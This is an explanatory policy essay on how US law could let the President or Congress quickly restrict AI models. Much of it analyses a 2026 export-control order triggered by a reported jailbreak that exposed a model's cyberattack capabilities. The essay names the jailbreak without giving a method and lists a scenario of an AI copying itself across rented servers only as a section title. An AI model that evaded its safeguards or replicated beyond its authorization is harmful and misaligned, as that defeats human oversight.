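# Emergency Powers and Legislation as Routes to Rapid AI Restrictions in the United States

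## What rapid AI restrictions would require under US law

Rapid AI restrictions are limits that a government places on an artificial intelligence (AI) system within hours or days, usually because the system has caused harm or officials believe it soon will. In the United States, the President and federal agencies can impose them only with power from the Constitution or an act of Congress. Congress has not passed a general licensing law for AI models, so officials who need to act quickly have to use older statutes, most of which Congress wrote for wars, trade and foreign threats, or ask Congress for a new law and wait for it to pass.

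Suppose an AI system has helped someone shut down a regional power grid, and federal officials want to act this week. They might want to cut off a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers and which users reach over the internet. That would take only one order, because one company controls access. They might instead want cloud providers to stop renting computing power to a customer or a class of customers. That is harder, because the providers first have to know who their customers are. Officials might also want to freeze payments through banks and card networks, which would work against a developer or user who needs money to keep a system running.

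The remaining restriction is stopping the release of open weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Open weights are weights that anyone can download. An order can keep the weights private only if it reaches the developer before the release, because even a day later people will have downloaded copies that the order cannot recall.

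### Statutes, declarations, orders, rules and letters

All four restrictions interfere with somebody's property or contracts, and a ban on publishing weights may also interfere with speech. Agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, so no agency can impose these restrictions on its own authority. Agency rules can bind the public as statutes do, but only "if authorized by Congress", according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2016). Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges decide what a statute authorizes without deferring to the agency's reading.

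Officials act through several kinds of document that are easy to confuse. A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the President signs, or that Congress passes again over a veto. It can create new powers. An emergency declaration only lets the President use powers that Congress has already written into statutes for emergencies, so declaring an AI emergency would not by itself restrict anyone. An executive order is the President's written instruction to the executive branch. It can tell the Commerce Department to use a power, but only one that Congress or the Constitution provides.

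A rule, or regulation, applies to everyone who fits its terms, and an agency normally has to consult the public before issuing one. A letter applying an existing statute or regulation to a single company is much quicker and can take effect as soon as it arrives. One did in June 2026, when a Commerce Department letter led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users within hours, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes.

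The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reviews eleven groups of existing powers and concludes that they could not support a full system for tracking and licensing advanced models without a new statute. But it also finds several statutes that might support something narrower, and an order against one model for one month would be far narrower than a permanent licensing system.

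### Declaring an emergency, and ending one

Some of those statutes can be used only during a national emergency. The *National Emergencies Act* (1976) sets the procedure for declaring one. Congress passed it after a Senate committee, set up to study the one emergency it believed was in force, found that there were four, including one declared in 1950 during the Korean War.

Declaring a national emergency is easy. The President signs a proclamation, sends it to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The National Emergencies Act doesn't define "national emergency" or impose a waiting period. However, officials can't use emergency powers until the President names the provisions of law they will act under, either in the proclamation or in an executive order. To restrict AI this way, the White House would therefore have to commit publicly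 to a particular statute, and challengers could argue that the restrictions don't meet that statute's conditions.

Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency lapses on its anniversary unless, in the preceding ninety days, the President publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress. The Act also directs each house to "meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency every six months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), Congress has treated this review as an opportunity more than a duty. A Senate committee met twice in 1979 and 1980 to review President Carter's emergency over Iran, and the Service found no public record of another such meeting until a House member introduced a resolution in the Congress of 2005–2006.

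Ending an emergency against the President's wishes is the difficult part. The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress can undo executive action only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the President. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the amendment, thought it changed little in practice because a disagreement between the President and a majority of Congress would lead to an impasse under either procedure. Still, Congress was left with considerably less power to end emergencies than it believed it had given itself in 1976.

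The main obstacle to ending an emergency is winning the votes, not delay. The Act gives a committee fifteen days to report a resolution and the full house three more to vote, and it sets the same deadlines for the other house, so a determined majority could put a resolution on the President's desk in little over a month. According to the Congressional Research Service, members had submitted sixteen termination resolutions by February 2025. One had become law, the 2023 resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency, which President Biden signed.

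The fight over President Trump's tariffs on Canada shows how far a majority vote to end an emergency can fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Senate voted 51 to 48 in April 2025 to end the emergency behind the tariffs (Council on Foreign Relations, *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs*, 2026). The House passed its own resolution in February 2026 by 219 to 211, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that only six Republicans had supported it and that a veto was certain. With the same number of members voting, an override in the House would have needed 287 votes. An AI restriction that rests on a declared emergency could therefore stay in force for years after Congress stopped supporting it, if the President wanted to keep it and the courts let it stand.

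### The steel seizure and Jackson's three categories

Presidents have also tried to act in a crisis without a statute. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike to begin at 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before the deadline, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The Secretary told the company presidents to stay on as managers for the government. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

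Two statutes allowed the government to seize property under certain conditions, which the government admitted it had not met. Its lawyers complained that the seizure procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, was too slow and "cumbersome" for an emergency already under way. Officials facing an AI incident would be tempted to make a similar argument, but the Court rejected it. Justice Black, writing for the Court, held that the President's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. He added that in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants in labor disputes.

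Lawyers today rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, who agreed with the result but thought that presidential power varies with what Congress has done. Jackson sorted cases into three categories:

1. The President acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. Power is then at its maximum, since the President has whatever the Constitution gives the office plus whatever Congress can delegate. Courts presume that the act is valid, and the challenger carries a heavy burden.
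2. Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. The President has to rely on the office's own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. The President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Power is then "at its lowest ebb", because the President keeps only those constitutional powers that Congress cannot override.

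The steel seizure fell into the third category because Congress had already provided by statute for getting supplies to the government and protecting the economy from strikes, and Truman had used none of those procedures. An emergency order restricting AI would risk falling into the same category if Congress had regulated the subject and exempted the activity the order targeted. The President would then be in a weaker position than if Congress had passed no law on the subject, since an order with no statute behind it might survive in the second category. An order against a hosted model under a statute that plainly covers hosted models would belong in the first.

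Jackson objected to an executive that could grant itself emergency powers, not to emergency powers themselves. He suspected the framers had feared that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", and he pointed to Weimar Germany, where governments suspended individual rights more than 250 times in thirteen years. He thought Britain's wartime powers were safer because Parliament had granted them and could dismiss the ministers who used them.

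The companies first won a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops someone from acting while a lawsuit is pending. To get one, a challenger generally has to show that it is likely to win, that without the order it will suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor the order. Truman's lawyers argued that the companies could collect compensation afterwards. The trial judge disagreed and granted the injunction on April 30, the court of appeals suspended it the same day, and the Supreme Court ruled on June 2, 55 days after the seizure.

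### Rulemaking and its exceptions

A restriction on a whole class of models or customers, rather than one company, would usually take the form of a rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), an agency normally makes rules by notice and comment. It publishes a proposal with the legal authority for it, invites public comment, considers the comments and responds to the significant ones, and then publishes a final rule. The agency must then generally wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect, or 60 days for a major rule (one with a large effect on the economy), according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) from GAO, the congressional watchdog.

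Federal rulemaking takes a long time. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* found a median of 401 days from a rule's first listing on the government's regulatory agenda to its final publication, and did not consider that excessive. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found an average of 4.4 years for economically significant rules that began with an advance notice asking for views. Both figures are old and mostly describe agencies that were in no particular hurry, but even a process several times faster than Cato's median would take months.

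The APA's exception for emergencies lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency then typically issues an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and accepts comments afterwards. Agencies do this often. GAO found that they cited good cause for 82 of the 116 major interim final rules it reviewed from 2013 to 2025, and for 41 of the 55 major rules they expedited in response to COVID-19. GAO did not judge whether the agencies were right to do so.

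Judges are warier of the exception. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, quote the federal appeals court in Washington, which has said that courts should construe it narrowly and accept it "only reluctantly". They also cite a similar case to AI from the Attorney General's 1947 manual on the APA. If aviation officials learned from an accident investigation that a safety rule had to change without delay, they could change it immediately. An agency could make the same argument with some confidence just after an AI system had caused serious damage. It would have a harder time if the harm were only a forecast, or if it had known of the danger for months and done nothing.

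A separate exception to notice and comment covers rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function". In a March 2025 notice, Secretary of State Rubio (2025) declared that every federal effort to control the transfer of "goods, services, data, technology, and other items" across US borders is a foreign affairs function. Taken at face value, that would exempt almost any rule on foreign users of American AI models. Claussen and Meyer (2025), in *The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'*, expected courts to reject such a broad reading. In 2026, a federal district court rejected a similar theory in an immigration case, observing that it would have covered practically every immigration rule. The government has appealed.

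Claussen and Meyer think the notice's more immediate purpose was to make preliminary injunctions harder to get. Many challengers win them by showing that an agency probably broke the APA's procedures, and a plausible claim to an exception weakens that showing. The good cause and foreign affairs exceptions only excuse an agency from consulting the public first. Congress must still have given it the power to issue the rule by statute.

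### The four executive tools

Officials who wanted to act this week would most likely turn to one of four tools. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President block or regulate transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency. A designation by the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) freezes a person's or entity's US property and bars US persons from dealing with them. Export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) let the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a license before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or foreign persons. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the President direct private industry for national defense.

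## The view that the President should use existing powers first

Some lawyers and officials think that when an AI system starts doing serious harm, the President should act at once under whichever existing statute fits best, and let Congress and the courts review the decision afterwards. They accept that an old statute will often fit a new danger badly, but they think waiting for a better law is riskier because the harm continues while Congress debates.

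### The deference thesis

The general argument is older than the current concern about AI. Law professors Eric Posner of the University of Chicago and Adrian Vermeule of Harvard developed it after the September 11 attacks. They argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that the government should have wide latitude to adjust policies and liberties in an emergency, using any legal instrument that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and that judges should not second-guess its security policy.

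In *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, Posner (2013) calls this the "deference thesis" and states it more cautiously. He writes that nobody thinks the executive should be completely unconstrained, and few people think courts should be exactly as strict in an emergency as at other times. The dispute is over how much benefit of the doubt the President should get, at least in the short term.

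Posner thinks the President should get a lot of deference. The executive is a hierarchy, so it can decide quickly, and it can keep secrets and employs people with training and experience in security threats. Congress and the courts would lose much of their value if they worked in secret, and a policy that looks sensible from public information may be useless or harmful in light of what the intelligence agencies know. Posner argues that voters will limit abuse by punishing a President who fails to protect them, because a President can hide what went into a counterterrorism policy but not whether attacks happen. This argument is weaker for an order meant to prevent harm from an AI model, because if no harm occurs after the model goes offline, voters can't tell whether the model was dangerous.

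Why not have Congress prepare in advance? Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, answer with an idea from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a crisis. Beforehand, nobody knows who will gain or lose from an emergency law, so no group of legislators has a strong reason to push for one. Once the crisis has begun, Congress has too many members, committees and procedures to manage it. Officials therefore get through the first days on "creative readings of old statutes":

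- In 1933, President Roosevelt regulated the banks under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917.
- After September 11, the Bush administration went after al Qaeda's money partly under IEEPA, which Congress had passed in 1977 to restrict the President's power to seize property in a crisis.
- In 2008, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG under a 1932 statute that allowed loans, by structuring what was in effect a purchase as a loan.

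Officials then ask Congress for new powers and get most, but not all, of what they want. In September 2001 the White House asked for open-ended authority to pre-empt terrorism, and Congress limited the use of force to groups connected to the attacks. But Posner and Vermeule think legislators who realize how little they know have no real choice except to hand over most of the power and hope for the best. They think judges defer for similar reasons. Judges lack the information to overrule officials, don't want to be blamed for obstructing an emergency measure, and usually rule after the measure has worked or failed.

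Much of this describes what Congress and the courts tend to do, which doesn't establish that they should do it. The pattern also has exceptions, such as the Supreme Court's quick ruling against Truman in the steel seizure case.

The law professor Stephen Holmes raises a deeper objection. He watched two nurses prepare his injured daughter for a blood transfusion. They read the blood type aloud from the bag and from her chart, then swapped and read both again. They followed a rule in an emergency because people under pressure make mistakes, and Holmes thinks Presidents should follow rules for the same reason. Posner replies that rules suit situations that recur. He argues that the government knew almost nothing about the threat on September 11, so it had no relevant rules and had to improvise.

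He concedes, however, that the case for deference would be weaker if al Qaeda attacked again, because officials now know more about it. By the same reasoning, a new kind of AI incident would justify much more improvisation than another jailbreak (a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are supposed to prevent). AI companies and officials already know that jailbreaks happen, and could agree in advance on how to respond.

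### Which powers could restrict AI

People who apply this argument to AI need to show that the President has suitable powers. A July 2024 survey by the Institute for Law & AI ranks existing authorities by their likely usefulness for tracking and licensing the chips that advanced models need, the training of those models, and their release.

The Institute put the Defense Production Act first. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had already used the Act to make developers report on their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of safety tests. The Institute thought a President could in theory go further and direct scarce chips to companies that met safety conditions, but considered this unlikely and said the move would be unprecedentedly aggressive.

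Export controls came second. The government had mainly used them to keep advanced chips from China, and the Institute expected new uses soon. IEEPA came third. The government could use it to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers or to require safety evaluations before a company sold AI services abroad. The next two powers would do little in the first week of a crisis. One was setting conditions on federal grants and contracts, which companies could avoid by refusing the money. The other was bringing consumer protection cases through the Federal Trade Commission, which might push developers into safety commitments through settlements.

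The Institute said that a full oversight system would "almost certainly" need a new statute, and that in the vast majority of cases a President should not create a licensing program for a transformative technology by "executive fiat". Its survey offers little support for building a permanent system on old statutes.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and the group Governing for Impact were more insistent, arguing in the Center's *The White House* that agencies "cannot and should not wait" to use the powers they have, even if Congress also needs to legislate. The President's options in the paper include the DPA and IEEPA as well as routine administrative measures. For example, the White House budget office could attach AI safeguards to federal grants or require agencies to consider AI whenever they write a significant rule. The two groups offered these ideas as options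 for discussion and said each needed more vetting.

They also pointed out that in 2020 the budget office had told agencies to list the statutes that let them regulate AI, and that agencies other than the Department of Health and Human Services generally failed to do so. A President who wants to act within hours of an incident would need that list beforehand.

Much of both documents is now out of date. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, including its instruction to collect developers' reports under the DPA. The budget office replaced the AI guidance on which the Center for American Progress had based many of its proposals. Rozenshtein recounts that Trump also rescinded a rule from late in Biden's term meant to put model weights under export control. The DPA was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

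The Institute's forecast about export controls did come true. In June 2026 the Trump administration used them against two AI models. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, describes this as the first use of export controls to halt access to a commercial model already in wide public use. The administration had dropped its predecessor's AI programs, but it still found the underlying statute useful when it wanted to act quickly.

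### The administration's defense of its June 2026 order

The order required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Both models had the same underlying abilities, including finding software flaws that attackers could exploit, but Fable had extra safeguards for general use.

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, gave the fullest public defense of the order the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a partner both sides trusted had found a jailbreak that gave Fable users access to Mythos's cyber capabilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The administration then issued the order "reluctantly"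 and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites Politico's quotation of a senior White House official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

This defense is better than a bare appeal to deference because it rests on the claims that the danger was serious, that officials tried a milder request first, and that the restriction would end when the danger did. Those are sensible conditions for any emergency order, and outsiders can in principle check whether officials met them.

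The two sides disagreed about the facts. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could produce the same results. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue. Another source told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier notice of a national security threat. If those sources are right, officials issued the order before they had tried all their alternatives.

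The episode supports what Posner and Vermeule say about speed. Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised the jailbreak with officials on a Thursday, and the Commerce Department's letter arrived on Friday evening. It is less clear whether the episode supports them on secrecy. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the White House acted partly out of concern that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, but could not establish how officials knew. Anthropic said the White House never raised the subject in their conversations about the jailbreak. Officials may well have had intelligence they couldn't share, but secrecy also made it difficult for anyone else to judge whether they were right.

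It also left their motives open to suspicion. Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. Posner and Vermeule (2007) pointed out in *The Credible Executive* that a President with good motives has no simple way to prove it, because one with bad motives can say the same things.

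### The premises of the argument

The case for using existing powers first depends on four premises. The last column of the table lists the later sections that test each one.

| Premise | Where to find the test |
|---|---|
| Harm grows by the hour, so waiting for Congress costs more than acting under an imperfect statute. | The view that Congress should grant emergency powers in advance; How fast Congress can act and how well its laws survive; A worked case: an AI copying itself across rented servers |
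| Existing powers reach the model, server or payment that officials need to stop. | Whether sanctions law can reach AI models, computing and payments; Whether export controls can cut off access to a model; Whether the Defense Production Act can restrict AI; How courts read emergency statutes after Loper Bright and the tariff ruling |
| Officials or judges can undo a mistaken order before it does lasting damage. | Whether court review comes soon enough to matter |
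| Congress can correct the President later. | The view that Congress must authorize restrictions on AI; How fast Congress can act and how well its laws survive |

The argument is attractive because of its third premise. If officials wrongly stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, the developer can still publish them a month later, but if officials wrongly allow publication, they can't get the weights back. It makes sense to risk a temporary mistake to avoid a permanent one, even on weak evidence.

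Civil libertarians object that temporary measures tend to stay. They compare emergencies to a ratchet, which lets government power increase but keeps it from falling all the way back. Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, reply that nobody has explained the mechanism. They ask why political conditions that can change enough to expand a power couldn't also change enough to shrink it. They also doubt that lasting change is always bad. In *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule (2004) credit the Civil War with emancipation and the Great Depression with Social Security.

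The recent record on AI gives them some support. Trump undid Biden's measures soon after taking office. In an episode that lasted 18 days, his own administration first let Anthropic offer Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies and then lifted the remaining restrictions, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Lifting an order doesn't undo all its effects, though. Investors value American AI companies partly on the expectation that customers worldwide will adopt their best models, and Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) warned that restrictions could limit that adoption. A Deutsche Bank strategist it quoted worried mainly about a ban that proved "more than a temporary blip". Politicians in France and Britain responded by calling for AI that Washington could not switch off, and one policy researcher said AI companies might become less open with the government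 about their models. These effects are hard to measure, but they could easily outlast an 18-day order.

In all these cases, a President reversed course. The evidence that Congress will do so is much weaker, and Posner and Vermeule themselves provide some of the best evidence that it won't. Congress set sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act, the main surveillance law after September 11, to expire unless renewed, but later made fourteen of them permanent. Posner and Vermeule also say that laws requiring Congress to take active steps against the President, such as the National Emergencies Act, have tended to become "dead letters". So the argument has to rely mostly on Presidents to correct their own mistakes, or on voters to choose a successor who will.

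Posner accepts something close to this. In *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed*, a post about a later book with Vermeule, he denies that he and Vermeule ever thought presidential power was unlimited. Congress delegated most of it and can formally take it back. But he expected that any new restraints Congress passed after a bad first Trump presidency would erode, as those of the 1970s had. He wrote that you don't always get the President or the Congress you want. Given a choice between action and gridlock, he still preferred action, partly because he thought gridlock would eventually lead to bad action anyway.

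## The view that Congress must authorize restrictions on AI

Other lawyers and policy analysts worry more about a President improvising restrictions than about gridlock in Congress. They want Congress to pass a law before the government switches off any AI models, setting out when the government may do so, what evidence it needs and how a company can appeal. They object to a President deciding alone, under a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose, though few of them deny that a model could be dangerous enough to restrict.

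### Emergencies that outlive their cause

The general case against emergency rule is much older than the AI dispute. One of its best-known advocates is Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) accepts that Congress can't always respond quickly enough to a sudden crisis, and that emergency powers are properly used to give the President extra power until the crisis passes or Congress has time to act. But she objects that Presidents now use these powers when there is no crisis and keep them after a crisis ends.

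By her count, declaring a national emergency makes 137 statutory powers available, including powers to shut down communications facilities and to freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval. Until 2019, Presidents rarely declared emergencies except to impose sanctions under IEEPA, and the few others followed sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. That year, President Trump declared one to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused the money, and remarked, "I didn't need to do this." He declared nine more in the first eight months of his second term. President Biden declared 11 in four years, and tried to use an emergency power to forgive student debt after Congress had failed to act.

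Declared emergencies can also outlast their stated cause. Trump announced that the "invasion" at the southern border was over, and weeks later relied on the same emergency to transfer hundreds of miles of border land to the Defense Department. He also declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office, citing insufficient supply. According to *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026), he renewed it a year later without further explanation, while his administration was trying to block new wind power.

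These cases help answer Posner and Vermeule's question about what makes emergency power a ratchet. A President can renew an emergency with a signature, but Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end one. Even getting a vote can be hard. Goitein reported in October 2025 that House leaders had blocked every attempt to end Trump's emergencies.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic was subject to even fewer formal checks. The administration only had to send a letter, because export control law doesn't require an emergency declaration, which the president would have had to renew each year and Congress could have voted to terminate.

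### Favoritism

Officials can abuse a power even when the danger is real. If the government hasn't published a standard for which models are too dangerous, it can restrict one company's model and leave a rival's alone, and outsiders can't tell whether the government had a good reason.

Many critics suspected this in Anthropic's case. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the jailbreak behind the order also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the Commerce Department left alone. A commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute argued that the rule of law requires officials to treat like cases alike, so other labs with similar models should have received letters too. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) noted that a federal judge had already found the Pentagon's supply chain designation of Anthropic an unconstitutional abuse of power. It added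 that some AI developers had made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

The judge's finding makes it reasonable to suspect that the June order was retaliation, although none of this proves it. A published standard would have given the administration a way to rebut that suspicion.

### The charge of unlegislated licensing

Adam Conner runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, which published his *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* in August 2026. He argues that the administration now decides what standards advanced models must meet, who gets early access and when companies can release them to the public. Congress never explicitly authorized such a system. Trump's June 2 executive order set up a voluntary framework for testing models and stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing.

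Conner answers that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Ten days after signing that order, the administration showed what it could do to a company that refused a request, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 because the government had asked it to. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the government was influencing releases, but weaker evidence that OpenAI complied for fear of being treated as Anthropic was, since it might have agreed anyway.

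Conner worries most about secrecy. He imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the President's family had invested. Under an unpublished framework, the public might not find out if such a thing happened.

Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He says Congress may need to give the President a clear, temporary power to restrict models. Whatever authority an administration used, he would require disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps let Congress override its decision.

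While Biden was in office, the Center for American Progress advised agencies not to wait for Congress. Its later change in emphasis may look partisan, but it also illustrates why people want limits in a statute. Powers that a group recommends for a President it trusts pass to a successor it doesn't trust. R Street Institute similarly expects later administrations to treat the June order as a tool they can use against any lab.

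Critics from left and right agree that Congress should act, but they want very different laws. Conner wants a robust system of federal oversight. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test models and perhaps license them. In *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, Chilson and Thierer (2026) want a balanced statute, but they have long opposed requiring government approval before AI models are released, like the approval the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for drugs. Anthropic is somewhere in between. Rozenshtein notes that days before the letter arrived, the company’s chief executive had called for giving the government power to block models that outside testers found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favoritism.

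The critics also treat three separate claims as one. The first is that existing statutes don't give officials the power to cut off a model. The second is that the statutes do grant this power, but officials shouldn't use it as they did in June. The third is that restrictions won't last without a statute behind them. Any of these could be true while the others are false, and they call for different remedies. A court can strike down an order that no statute supports, whereas the administration could fix bad procedures itself.

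### Whether existing statutes grant the power

The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Officials can track a piece of military equipment by its serial number and visit the site where the buyer is supposed to be using it. They can't do this with a hosted model, because users can sign up with an email address, disguise their location and forward the model's answers to anyone abroad.

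The government has a good reply to this view. The Atlantic Council notes in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* that the Bureau of Industry and Security has controlled exports of encryption software for decades. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless gives the government's case that the controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that an AI model with civilian and military uses is exactly what they are meant to cover.

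R Street's examples show that the order was hard to enforce selectively, which is a separate question from whether it was lawful. Anthropic's control of the servers was a very effective chokepoint, but the company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones. Companies would have the same difficulty if Congress passed a new statute barring foreign users.

A narrower legal argument poses a bigger problem for the government. Under the export regulations, a company "exports" technology to a foreign person inside the United States when it releases the technology to that person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) points out that someone who sends Fable a prompt gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. If that isn't a release, the Commerce Department had no authority to cut off foreign users within the United States. The department could reply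 that access gives the technology away because rivals who collect enough of Fable's answers can train their own models on them. The essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because the department has said that potential access to a technology is not a release.

Rozenshtein also doubts that existing export law covers remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote use of controlled technology under that law, presumably because members thought it wasn't already covered. Even so, he considers the government's overall position plausible, because export law clearly applies to the weights and might cover particular outputs, such as instructions that would help an adversary carry out a cyberattack.

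A new statute could settle whether access counts as an export, but it couldn't remove a constitutional objection to the restriction. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for them.

### Whether officials should use the power this way

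Rozenshtein thinks the order's main problem is that it had no standards. Even if a court upheld it, he thinks Congress would have to decide when the government may switch off a model and what process it must follow.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* focuses more on secrecy and unequal treatment. The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters requiring licenses for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. It had never used one as broadly as in this directive, which covered every foreign national in the world, including those in the United States. When the article appeared, the government hadn't published the directive or explained why it had chosen only Anthropic. The article suggests that the department publish guidance, which it could do without Congress, explaining the threat, what a company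 must do to remove it and whether other models are likely to have the same problem.

*Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) describes a fuller procedure. Officials would give the company written notice, tell it about the jailbreak in confidence, and allow it a fixed period to patch its safeguards. They would take stronger measures only if the patch failed, starting by restricting the dangerous function or limiting who could use the model. Maldonado cites the limited return of Mythos to vetted US institutions as proof that a milder restriction was available. She would also require officials to show that users couldn't get the same ability from an open-weight or foreign model.

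This procedure seems sensible for an ordinary jailbreak. It works less well in an emergency, because the model stays online while the company prepares the patch. Maldonado makes an exception for a credible risk of catastrophic harm, but the two sides in June disagreed about whether such a risk existed. Somebody would still have to decide quickly, on incomplete evidence, whether the exception applied.

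Putting a power in a statute also doesn't guarantee that it will have clear limits. By Diamond's count, Congress has passed nearly 100 emergency provisions that require the President to declare an emergency but don't otherwise meaningfully restrict when he may invoke them. One lets the President waive limits on investing in domestic industry under the Defense Production Act. Trump used his energy emergency to invoke it, and Diamond thinks a court might find no legal standard for judging that decision. A new AI statute that let the President restrict any model that "threatens national security" would also lack clear limits.

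Companies might also capture a licensing system, getting the regulator to serve their interests. The Cato Institute expects any federal agency that approves AI models to become captured and politicized. Chilson and Thierer suspect that Anthropic would welcome licensing, and they quote Sacks's accusation that the company is pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Cato still considers the informal system worse in some ways. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under congressional oversight, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House over evidence that officials had given it only verbally.

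Even with better procedures, Congress would face a hard choice when it wrote the standards. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that weak controls let adversaries obtain dangerous technology, while strict ones push customers toward foreign competitors. He has seen strict controls have that effect with night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption, and he sees "no clear better choice" for AI.

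### Whether restrictions without a statute will last

Maldonado wants Congress to put the June 2 executive order into law so that later administrations can't easily reverse it. The Trump administration quickly ended Biden's AI measures, which supports her argument.

This seems to conflict with Goitein's complaint that emergency measures last too long, but both points are right about different situations. A measure without its own statute generally lasts as long as the President wants, which could be 18 days or many years. Neither companies nor people who want lasting protection from dangerous models can plan around it.

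Being short-lived may be an advantage for an emergency restriction, since the order ought to end once the danger has passed. Durability matters much more for requirements that have to work for years, such as testing every new model before release.

The government can also use a temporary order to get lasting changes. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's terms for lifting the June controls. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. Those commitments apply to future models as well as the two in dispute. They may well be good, but Congress had no part in setting them, and other companies still don't know what would satisfy the government.

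The greatest weakness of insisting on a statute is that it may come too late. On December 2, 2026, nearly six months after the order, Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, were still urging Congress to act decisively. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, reports that members of the incoming Congress want strict AI regulation, but any bill has to survive a veto from a President who prefers light-touch regulation.

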